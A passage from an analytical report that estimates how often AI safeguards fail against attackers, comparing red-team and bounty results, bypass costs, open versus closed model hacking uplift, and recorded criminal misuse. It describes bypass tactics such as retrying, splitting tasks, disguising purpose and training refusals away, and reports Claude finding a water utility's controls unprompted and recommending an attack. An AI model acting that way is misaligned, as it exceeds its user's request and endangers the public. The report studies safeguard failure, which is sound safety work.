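This assumes that a ban is final. An attacker who can open five accounts, one after another, gets five tries, each with a 17 percent chance of success, which raises q to about 60 percent. Identity checks limit how many accounts one person can open, so they lower q even if they never stop a harmful request.

Safeguards are more likely to stop an attack that needs help with several steps. If an attacker needs help with five steps and gets one try at each, safeguards that let each try through half the time will let only about 3 percent of attackers get help with all five. With three tries at each step, the chance of passing a step rises to 87.5 percent, and about 51 percent of attackers finish. A developer who reports that attackers completed 3 percent of long tasks should therefore also report how many tries they had at each step.

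### One method that works for many attackers

The steps are not independent for an attacker with a universal bypass, because whatever gets past the safeguards at the first step will probably get past them at the others. The chance of finishing all five steps is then close to the chance of getting the bypass, which could be far more than the 3 percent implied by five independent 50 percent chances. Anthropic gives this dependence between steps as a reason to treat broad bypasses as more severe in its draft scale.

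When attackers share bypasses, their chances of success are no longer independent. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 0.1 percent chance of finding a universal bypass. If anyone who finds one keeps it secret, one person gets through on average, and q is 0.1 percent. If the first person to find one shares it with the others, there is a 63 percent chance that somebody finds one and all 1,000 get through. The expected value of q rises to 63 percent, although nobody has become better at finding bypasses. In practice, q would be near zero until somebody shared a method, then near 100 percent until the developer blocked it.

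Most bypasses are of limited use to an attacker. In its account of the June 2026 bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic distinguishes minor bypasses, which only reach requests that the filters block as a precaution, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. Anthropic also reports that a new filter blocks the June method in over 99 percent of cases, but that figure covers only one known method, and attackers can use others.

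Testers disagree on how much a method must unlock to count as universal. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, requires it to work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking. If a method worked on exactly three-quarters of requests, an attacker who needed five answers would get all five 24 percent of the time with one try at each, and 72 percent of the time with two tries at each.

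### The tests of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic and outside testers tried to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against hacking before the model's release in June 2026. Several ran their tests on Opus 4.8, fitted with nearly the same safeguards. All the results below come from Anthropic's system card.

| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task, with restarts | Completed 5% of short tasks |
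| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two bypasses, each for a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one approach, about five more seeking a universal bypass | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal bypass |
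| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No bypass |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known methods | No help with single hacking requests |

The public bounty shows how much the unit matters. Two successes in 100,000 attempts is a failure rate of 0.002 percent, but it is also one success for every 500 hours of work. If successes come at that steady rate, someone who spends a 40-hour week on it has about an 8 percent chance of finding a bypass. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two successes, and the true rate could easily be three times higher.

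Both successes were on the simpler tasks, so the rate for a serious attack is probably lower. But the participants faced limits that a criminal might not. They had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks on a large scale, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a filter blocked it.

Participants in the private bounty attacked Fable 5 itself and failed in all 2,000 tries, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.15 percent per try. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 independent tries and no risk of a ban would have a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

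The automated attacker's 5 percent is the closest of these figures to a campaign rate, because it includes retries. The attacker was a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without trained refusals. It could split a task into smaller pieces and start again when a filter blocked it, as a person might. Using the same method, it completed 57 percent of the tasks on Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards, and 73 percent on Opus 4.7. Anthropic had chosen tasks that its older models could usually do, so the attacker probably failed against Fable 5 because of the safeguards, not because the model lacked the ability.

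Still, the 5 percent is a share of tasks, not attackers, and q depends on which tasks attackers want done. If they all wanted one of the easy tasks, q could be much higher, and if they all wanted a long intrusion into a company's network, it could be near zero. Anthropic says in its launch announcement that some of the tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server, and that it had not yet seen a successful bypass on more complex and realistic tasks.

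AISI's result is more worrying for the long run. Its testers needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Two days later they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably finish a long one. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model, and was working on changes that might close this gap. The result from the first few hours could be enough for an attacker who wants advice, but not for one who wants the model to do the whole job.

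Some of the more impressive results come from tests in which nobody tried to get around the safeguards. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, a benchmark of attacks on the Chrome browser's code engine, the filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. This shows that the filters recognise open hacking very well, but it is weak evidence that they would catch someone who disguises it.

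The 3 percent figure for single requests is an average across 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, from child safety to violence, in seven languages, so many of the requests have nothing to do with hacking or weapons. The figure falls to about 1.5 percent with the standard instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website. Using either number in the retry formula would give a high q for cyberattacks, although the outside partner found that Fable 5 helped with none of the partner's single hacking requests.

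Soon after the release, Hall (2026) reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 bypasses already known to the security group 0DIN worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished testing, so the full count could be higher. The drop from 130 to 11 is real progress, but because an attacker needs only one working method, it lowers q only if the remaining methods are harder to find or unlock less than the ones that stopped working.

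These tests suggest that few amateurs could have got serious hacking help from Fable 5 at its release. They are much weaker evidence about experts who have weeks to work. Anthropic expected the safeguards to hold for several days of continuous attack by top experts, and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that people would probably find universal bypasses eventually. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a bypass of critical severity, the top level of its scale, but that does not rule out less serious ones.

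### What experts can do in a few hours

AISI often measures how long its testers take to find a universal bypass. This time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. But the testers had still broken the safeguards of every leading model they tried, Davies said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work.

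In 2026, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to find a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported. The method worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version was effective.

AISI found universal bypasses for GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. The bypasses worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. They also seemed to leave the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks unchanged, so an attacker using them would lose little of the model's help. OpenAI fixed the specific bypasses AISI reported, but AISI expected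 that more testing would find similar ones.

In July 2026, FAR.AI got what looks like the opposite result for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* measures safeguard failure by how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a universal bypass. The researchers broke known attacks into their basic parts, built software that recombines the parts automatically, and calculated the attacker's cost of finding a bypass with that software.

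| Closed model | Estimated cost of finding a universal bypass |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58, or $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |

AISI and FAR.AI can both be right about GPT-5.6. AISI's experts attacked the model before launch, and FAR.AI tested it after OpenAI had blocked the methods those experts found. FAR.AI also assumed a low-effort attacker who relies on known ideas, whereas AISI's testers develop new ones. So the safeguards probably stop most casual attackers and far fewer experts. FAR.AI found that expertise raised the number of universal bypasses about tenfold for some models.

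The costs for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are so low that almost any attacker could afford them. An attacker would still need something like FAR.AI's software, but some of the working methods used parts that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. For these models, q could be close to 1, at least for attackers the developer doesn't ban first.

OpenAI reports that, on its own set of hacking bypass tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the previous-generation GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate per request therefore fell by almost 80 percent, from 41 percent to 8.5 percent. But if someone made ten independent tries, the chance that at least one would succeed would fall only from over 99 percent to 59 percent.

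That calculation probably makes Astra's safeguards look weaker than they are, because it counts only the model's own refusals, and a request also has to get past OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI applies a stricter version of the model's rules to accounts it considers high-risk, so someone whose first attempts look suspicious may find later ones harder. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that Astra resists bypasses better than GPT-5.6 Sol over longer tasks too. But OpenAI chose the tests, and a different set could give a very different percentage.

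### Turning effort into a number of attackers

To get q from an expert's six hours, a developer has to estimate how long ordinary attackers would need and how many of them would give up first. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to do this as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. Their example concerns novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who would have to work for more than two weeks to have any chance of causing large-scale harm.

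The developer first asks specialists to write a set of requests that such a person would need to make. It then pays a red team (people who attack a system to test it) to get answers to those requests despite the safeguards. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). Each tester's results are plotted as a curve showing how many requests they had got answered after each day of work.

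In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score, instead of actually banning them. Real bans would make these curves hard to read, because testers would spend much of their time opening new accounts. A separate team finds out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

In the model described earlier, attackers eventually reach the same chance of success as with an unprotected AI model, and these curves show how long the safeguards delay them. The safeguards prevent harm because some attackers give up before then.

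The number who do depends on how long people are willing to keep going. Suppose an attack takes 20 days with an unprotected model, and attackers' patience follows an exponential distribution with an average of 30 days, so that a fixed share of those remaining give up each day. Of 100 people who start, 51 would last the 20 days. The table shows the effect of adding more delay through safeguards, with q as a share of those 51.

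| Delay from safeguards | People who finish, out of 100 | q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 100% |
| 5 days | 43 | 85% |
| 15 days | 31 | 61% |
| 30 days | 19 | 37% |
| 90 days | 3 | 5% |

With these assumptions, for safeguards to fail for only 5 percent of attackers, they have to delay each attacker by about three months. If every attacker could do what AISI's testers did to GPT-5.5 in six hours, q would be about 98 percent. If a novice took 50 times as long as the experts, the delay would be about 38 working days and q would be about 29 percent. Even when a test measures expert effort precisely, q is very uncertain because nobody knows the right multiple or has good data on how patient attackers are.

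Sharing bypasses adds to the uncertainty, because a novice who gets a method from someone else skips the delay of finding one. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue after release, with testers searching social media and black markets for bypasses. The developer would also buy a bypass on a black market if its price fell to what a novice might pay. Even FAR.AI's estimate of more than $14,000 could be within the budget of a novice with just under $30,000.

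In another simulation, a universal bypass suddenly appeared and made the safeguards useless. In this example, the risk took three months to rise above the limit because novices still needed a long time to carry out their plans. A developer that fixed the safeguards or restricted access within one month would keep the risk below the limit.

The simulation assumes that a public bypass wouldn't lead more people to attempt an attack, which seems optimistic if the news spreads widely. Clymer and colleagues also acknowledge that their method is hard to justify for attacks that take only a few days or a handful of requests. It fits a long project to make a biological weapon much better than it fits a criminal who needs one working exploit.

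### Refusals on a private copy

FAR.AI reported in November 2026 that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3 percent of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4 percent after a bypass. The 0.3 percent figure is lower than Fable 5's 3 percent, though the two tests used different requests. Comparing only those two figures could make the open model seem safer.

Other open models refuse less often. NIST published a joint finding by AISI and CAISI that the earlier Kimi K3's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. Simple techniques also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards most of the time.

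Stronger refusals would help less than one might expect against someone with a private copy, who has no account to lose. With b at zero, the ban formula gives q = p / p, or 100 percent, for any p above zero, provided that the attacker keeps trying. If p is 0.3 percent, about 95 percent of attackers would succeed within 1,000 independent tries, and a program on their own machine can make those tries without anyone seeing the failures.

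Attackers can also change p by training the safeguards away, rather than relying on luck. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed attempts to make models resist harmful modification.

Most attackers wouldn't need to do that much. *Security Stress Test*, also from FAR.AI, tested the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found that people could reuse one fixed piece of text to get harmful answers to many different requests. In the safety case's terms, once one skilled person has spent the time needed to get past the safeguards, everyone who copies the method or downloads the altered model faces almost no delay.

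## How much harm extra capability adds

When an attacker bypasses a model's safeguards, how much harm the model's help adds depends on the crime. For the same two models, the uplift ratio r can be 1 for one crime and too large to measure for another.

### Flat, gradual and threshold harms

A weak model is already good enough for some crimes. Kapoor and colleagues noted that by 2024, open models let people with no special skill make fake sexual images of real people. A better model may make the images more realistic, but a mediocre image causes most of the harm to the victim. Harm therefore barely rises with capability, so r is close to 1 and the break-even failure rate is close to 100 percent. Even a closed model with poor safeguards does less harm here than an open model with none.

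Harm from fraud rises more gradually with capability. *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) describes criminals using AI to improve phishing messages and copy websites. A more capable model might write more convincing messages and keep more conversations going at once, and each improvement brings in a few more victims. If a fraudster steals 30 percent more with the closed model than with the open one, and would steal nothing without either, r is 1.3 and the break-even rate is 77 percent.

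Other attacks do no harm until every part works. A half-built exploit doesn't get anyone into a computer, and a novice who can't complete one essential laboratory step has no biological weapon. As long as only the closed model can help an attacker make every part work, r has no upper limit and the break-even rate is zero. Once the open model can do it too, r falls towards 1.

Few real thresholds are this sharp, but CAISI uses a formula that shows how the same lead in capability can produce very different ratios. The formula comes from the statistics of school exams. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

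p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A fixed rise in capability therefore multiplies the odds of success, p / (1 − p), by the same factor on every task. On CAISI's charts, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten. The table shows the effect of a 400-point lead on three imaginary tasks, assuming that attackers can't succeed unaided and that every success does equal harm.

| Task | Stronger model succeeds | Weaker model succeeds | Ratio | Break-even rate |
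|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 91% | 1.1 | 92% |
| Medium | 50% | 9% | 5.5 | 18% |
| Hard | 1% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 10% |

The ratio can't go above 10 on a single task, however hard it is. But if an attack requires three tasks of medium difficulty in a row, the stronger model completes it 12.5 percent of the time and the weaker one 0.075 percent. That makes the ratio about 166 and the break-even rate 0.6 percent.

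### What a lead in months measures

In July 2026, AISI measured how far open models trail closed ones by giving both kinds the same 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It matched each open model to the closed models with the closest success rates and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months.

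The upper end of AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from its 32-step simulated attack on a company network. In that test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model even when it was new. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Still, one would expect a longer lag on the longer attack if small differences in reliability compound from step to step.

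AISI's figure of six to ten months for 2025 comes from internal tests of open models released between January and September that year. The gap has narrowed since, but mostly on work that doesn't need an expert. Of the 70 tasks, 43 need no more than about three years' experience in cybersecurity, and only eight need ten years or more. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 at every level, though eight tasks are too few to measure a lag precisely. AISI also warns that the result applies only to hacking and doesn't predict whether open models will match the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

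Barry's estimate of six to seven months uses a hacking version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on it, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). When Epoch AI made the comparison in October, those two models were about seven and six months old.

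Epoch AI counted back from October, but AISI counts from the open model's release. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so AISI's method would give a lag of only four or five months for the same scores. Defenders who want to know how long they have before an open model catches up need the time between releases, but an attacker choosing a model in October would compare GLM-5.3 with the best closed models available then, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored 171 points. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

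The estimated gap also depends on which benchmarks are used. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It finds that public benchmarks understate how far behind open models are by almost a factor of two. If that also holds for hacking, the lag Epoch AI estimated could be closer to a year than to half a year. Part of the difference may arise because testers sometimes run open models through hosting companies whose copies perform worse than the originals.

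### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

In July 2026 CAISI published separate scores for GLM-5.2 and several closed models, which give a rough idea of r for different kinds of work. CAISI had switched off the closed models' filters for these tests, so the scores show what an attacker could get from a closed model after a bypass that didn't reduce its capability.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
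|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Hard hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

If uplift were proportional to the ExploitBench score, r would be 2.7 for Mythos Preview and 1.8 for Opus 4.8, with break-even rates of 37 and 56 percent. If it were proportional to the science-question score instead, r would be almost exactly 1 for every model, because they all score near the top of the scale. Scores this close together are very weak evidence about biological weapons, because they can't show which models could guide a novice through laboratory work.

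The ExploitBench ratios are also misleading because the benchmark gives partial credit. A model can earn up to 16 points for each of 41 flaws in Chrome's code engine. It gets some points for reaching the faulty code or crashing the program, and all 16 for running arbitrary code on the target. A model can therefore collect many points without building an exploit that would let an attacker take control.

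In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the open model Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview's July score was only 1.8 times Kimi K3's. But Kimi K3 took full control in none of the 41 cases, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Even if Kimi K3's true success rate were 7 percent, about the highest rate consistent with 41 failures, the best models would be seven times as likely to succeed.

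The results for the 32-step attack are similar. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5, a ratio of 1.7. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so counting steps understates the gap between the models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. By that measure, r is between 6 and 7 for an attacker who can't take over when the model gets stuck. With only ten attempts, however, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

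The gap in scores didn't last. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3 (2026)* gives GLM-5.3 an ExploitBench score of 54.4 percent in August, about a month after CAISI published its results. Z.ai and CAISI may have run the benchmark differently, but if the scores are comparable, Mythos Preview's advantage shrank from a factor of 2.7 to 1.05. GLM-5.3 also beat the newer Mythos 5 on another benchmark, CyberGym, by 84.5 to 83.8 percent. However, Epoch AI suspects that the best models have essentially reached CyberGym's ceiling, in which case the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

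### Capability lost in a bypass

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's own safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 published bypasses. But when CAISI asked it to build exploits for ten ExploitBench flaws without stating a criminal purpose, it never refused in up to 300 messages per task.

The bypasses often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. CAISI measured detail by counting how many of the keywords expected in a useful answer appeared in the response. This measure is crude, because a short answer may include the one fact an attacker needs. But it does show that a bypass can get the model to answer and still give the attacker less information than the model could have provided.

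The same can happen with a closed model. An attacker may have to disguise the purpose of a request, split the work into small pieces, or leave out information the model needs to do it well. Some filters also pass suspicious requests to a weaker model. If a share k of the closed model's uplift survives the bypass, its effective uplift is k × u_closed, and with the other terms equal the break-even rate becomes

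q* = 1 / (k × r)

If r is 5 and the bypass doesn't reduce the uplift, the break-even rate is 20 percent. If the bypass removes half of the uplift, the break-even rate rises to 40 percent. If it removes four-fifths, the closed model can't do more harm even when its safeguards fail every time.

Someone with a private copy of an open model can often avoid this loss. GLM-5.2 built exploits without a bypass, and an attacker who retrains a model to remove its refusals can choose a method that barely damages the model. Customers of a closed model have to use whichever bypass still works.

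Some bypasses reduce a model's capability much more than others. AISI's bypasses of GPT-5.6 seemed to leave its hacking scores unchanged, so k was about 1. In a long attack, a small loss can matter a great deal. If a model succeeds at each of 32 steps 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole attack 3.4 percent of the time. If a bypass lowers its success at each step to 85 percent, it completes the attack only 0.55 percent of the time, so k is about 0.16. For a crime that a weak model can already help someone commit, the same loss would make almost no difference.

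### Thresholds that moved in 2026

At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could complete any of the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from the security firm Irregular. Closed models began to complete some of them in early 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 later became the first open model to do so. GLM-5.2 had completed none. Until Kimi K3 arrived, the break-even rate was close to zero for an attacker who needed one of the attacks that only closed models could complete. Kimi K3 still solved none of Irregular's harder tests of research on real software, so it had not crossed every capability threshold.

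An experiment by Epoch AI shows how easy an attack can become once an open model is capable enough. When the makers of Firefox repair a security flaw, the repaired code is often public before users receive the update, and a skilled attacker can work out the flaw from the repair. This used to take time and scarce expertise. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 did this for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. For each version, the model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

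Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. The researchers ran it through hosting companies and met no refusals, though they had described the work as a security exercise. They spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total because they first had to build a realistic test environment and try different approaches. If an attacker had to repeat all of that, six attacks would cost about $17,000 each, but each additional attack would cost about $1,000.

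Closed models had crossed a similar threshold earlier in the year. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. GLM-5.3 succeeded six times out of six, but on an easier test. It could use any flaw that worked against a given version and only had to read a file, whereas Anthropic counted exploits for individual patches. Still, an attacker needs only one working exploit for each version, so by October a restricted closed model offered little extra help with this task.

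The same approach failed on Chrome, although Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 on the attempt. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. One candidate they name is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due out in early November. Fasano and colleagues had found GLM-5.3 almost as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, including for Chrome's code engine. But a model that can exploit a flaw it is given may still fail to compromise a whole, up-to-date browser.

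Defenders can move a threshold too. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also depended on a previously unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October version. This should make similar attacks harder.

Closed models have meanwhile passed a harder test. *AISI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy (2026)* describes a simulated network with stronger security than the 32-step one and no deliberately planted way in. With their hacking safeguards switched off, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If no open model can do this yet, an attacker who gets this help from a closed model gains a capability they couldn't get by downloading an open one.

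### From test scores to victims

Anthropic notes that attackers who have an exploit still have to find targets, deliver it and avoid detection, all of which take time and money. Steps that are equally hard with either model leave r unchanged.

Extra capability may add no harm if an attacker lacks the capacity to use it. Suppose the closed model builds ten working exploits a month and the open model builds five, but a ransomware gang has enough people to use only two. The closed model's score is twice as high, but the gang does the same damage with either model, so r is 1. If AI agents later take over breaking in and negotiating ransoms, the gang might be able to use all ten, and r would rise to 2.

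Many criminals don't need new exploits. Sanabria writes that opportunistic attackers still succeed with years-old flaws, and had seen no increase in the use of previously unknown flaws by September 2026. A large lead on ExploitBench may be worth almost nothing to these criminals. Sanabria expects them to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out a whole attack, because they prefer whatever takes the least work.

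A model's advantage can also be in a step where the attacker doesn't need much help. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its advantage in finding them was less certain. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations did rise around its release, reaching 262 percent above the 2025 level in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million of free use to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. An attacker who has more trouble finding flaws than exploiting them would gain less from Mythos Preview than its ExploitBench score suggests.

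The value of r also depends on the attacker's skill. The best closed models finished the 32-step attack about 65 percent of the time, and Kimi K3 finished it 10 percent of the time. For a novice who would fail alone and can't help a model that gets stuck, r is therefore 6.5 and the break-even rate is 15 percent. An expert who would succeed 20 percent of the time alone, and half the time when taking over from a stalled model, would succeed 82.5 percent of the time with the best closed models and 55 percent with Kimi K3. The uplifts over working alone are 62.5 and 35 percentage points, so r is 1.8 and the break-even rate is 56 percent. Novices gain the most from the stronger model in this example, but they are also the attackers safeguards are most likely to stop.

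Faster repairs reduce the harm from both models but can increase the ratio between the two harms. Suppose the closed model turns a published repair into an exploit in half a day, the open model takes two days, and harm is proportional to the time the attacker has before users receive the update.

| Time until users have the update | Time left with the closed model | Time left with the open model | r | Break-even rate |
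|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 6.5 days | 5 days | 1.3 | 77% |
| 3 days | 2.5 days | 1 day | 2.5 | 40% |
| 2 days | 1.5 days | None | No limit | 0% |

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, and Ament and colleagues think that may be too slow. If browser makers cut the delay to two days, the closed model would become the more dangerous of the two in this example, even though attackers using it would have less than a quarter of the time they had before.

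## What recorded misuse shows about the models attackers use

The best evidence of which models attackers choose comes from real crimes, since tests can only show how much help an attacker could get from a model. Most of this evidence comes from companies that run closed models, because they can see what their customers ask for.

### Spying and extortion with Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, so they don't represent ordinary misuse.

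A suspected Russian espionage group used Claude at every stage of its attacks. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it evaded detection. The group also broke into a North African government's technology authority and stole more than 300,000 national identity records.

Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same attacker collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

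These attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The only misuse Anthropic found of its stronger Fable and Mythos models was one case of illicit distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. It doesn't harm a victim directly, but if the copy has no safeguards, attackers can use some of the original model's abilities without having to bypass its safeguards.

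Fable's safeguards may be why nobody used it in these attacks, but there are other possible explanations. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and then suspended access for a time, so the public had it for less than three of the nine months. Only selected partners could use Mythos. Investigations also take time, and some attackers may have avoided detection.

The attackers in these cases did serious damage without Anthropic's best models, which weakens the argument that the worst attacks need the best model. By the summer, open models were only a few months behind Opus at hacking, so some of the attackers might have done much the same with an open model. If so, the harm Claude added was much smaller than the total damage in these cases.

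People outside the AI companies have found similar misuse. Lawfare cites an OALABS Research report on a single hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) describes an attacker with no background in industrial control systems who used Claude to look for targets. Claude found the controls of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, though nobody had asked it to look for one, and recommended an attack on them, which failed.

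### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second.

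About two-thirds of the 832 account holders used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, or moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Those 54 scored 56 on average, compared with 47 for the whole group. The attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their score, so people without much skill were also getting help with dangerous work.

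Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Suppose there were 2,000 minor attackers and 1,000 serious ones in each half of the year. If Anthropic caught 20 percent of each group in the first half, it would have banned 400 minor attackers and 200 serious ones, so serious attackers would make up 33 percent of the bans. If it caught 51 percent of the serious attackers in the second half and still 20 percent of the minor ones, that share would rise to 56 percent, even though the attackers hadn't changed.

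Better detection could therefore explain the whole rise only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times as good at catching serious attackers, relative to minor ones, in half a year. That would be a large improvement, and Guru and colleagues also saw attackers ask for more help with work inside networks they had already entered, so at least some of the change is probably real.

The sample also leaves out some of the accounts Anthropic banned, because Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail to classify the attacker's methods. Someone who asked for one piece of malware and then stopped is less likely to be in the sample than someone Claude helped for weeks. The 56 percent is therefore a share of well-documented attackers, not of everyone who tried to misuse Claude.

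### Logs from attackers' computers

Programming tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini log what users type. Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected many of these logs from attackers' computers, and *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes their contents.

Safeguards gave little protection. Most of the attackers got the models to comply without sophisticated methods, across different models and companies. When one model refused, the attacker switched to an uncensored version, which did the task. Another model began to resist someone running attacks that flood websites with traffic, but only after it had helped build the tools.

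The results depended heavily on the attacker's skill. Novices made malicious programs that worked but did little, and they couldn't improve them much. Skilled attackers got sophisticated, complex programs. Guru and colleagues found only a weak link between skill and risk, but their score measures how dangerous an attacker's use of Claude was, while Biasini looks at the quality of what the attacker produced. These findings can both be true because a novice can ask for help with a very dangerous task and still do it badly.

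These logs suggest that q is high for criminals who want help with ordinary malicious programming. But in Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker completed only 5 percent of short hacking tasks on Fable 5. The difference isn't surprising, because the people in the logs used many different models, most of which probably had weaker safeguards than Fable 5. Much of what they asked for also looks like legitimate security work, which developers don't want to block.

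The sample probably makes safeguards look worse than they are. Everyone in it was using a cloud tool, and someone who gave up after a few refusals would leave a short log or none. Some were looking for vulnerabilities to report for a reward, which can be legal. Biasini also doesn't say what percentage of attackers succeeded, so these logs give no estimate of q more precise than "most".

The logs don't show how many criminals use open models. Someone who had only run a private model would have no log from these services, and a careful criminal might have deleted theirs.

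### Criminals who prefer open models

The security company ReliaQuest (2026) reported in June that people on criminal forums routinely complain about the safeguards on Claude, Grok and ChatGPT. One person called GPT models "unusable for a long time now". Ways to get past the safeguards still circulate, but they are too unreliable for many attackers.

ReliaQuest found that criminals had come to prefer open models without safeguards, such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. Forum members know these models are less capable, but like them because they behave predictably, run privately, and don't depend on a provider that could end the session halfway through a job.

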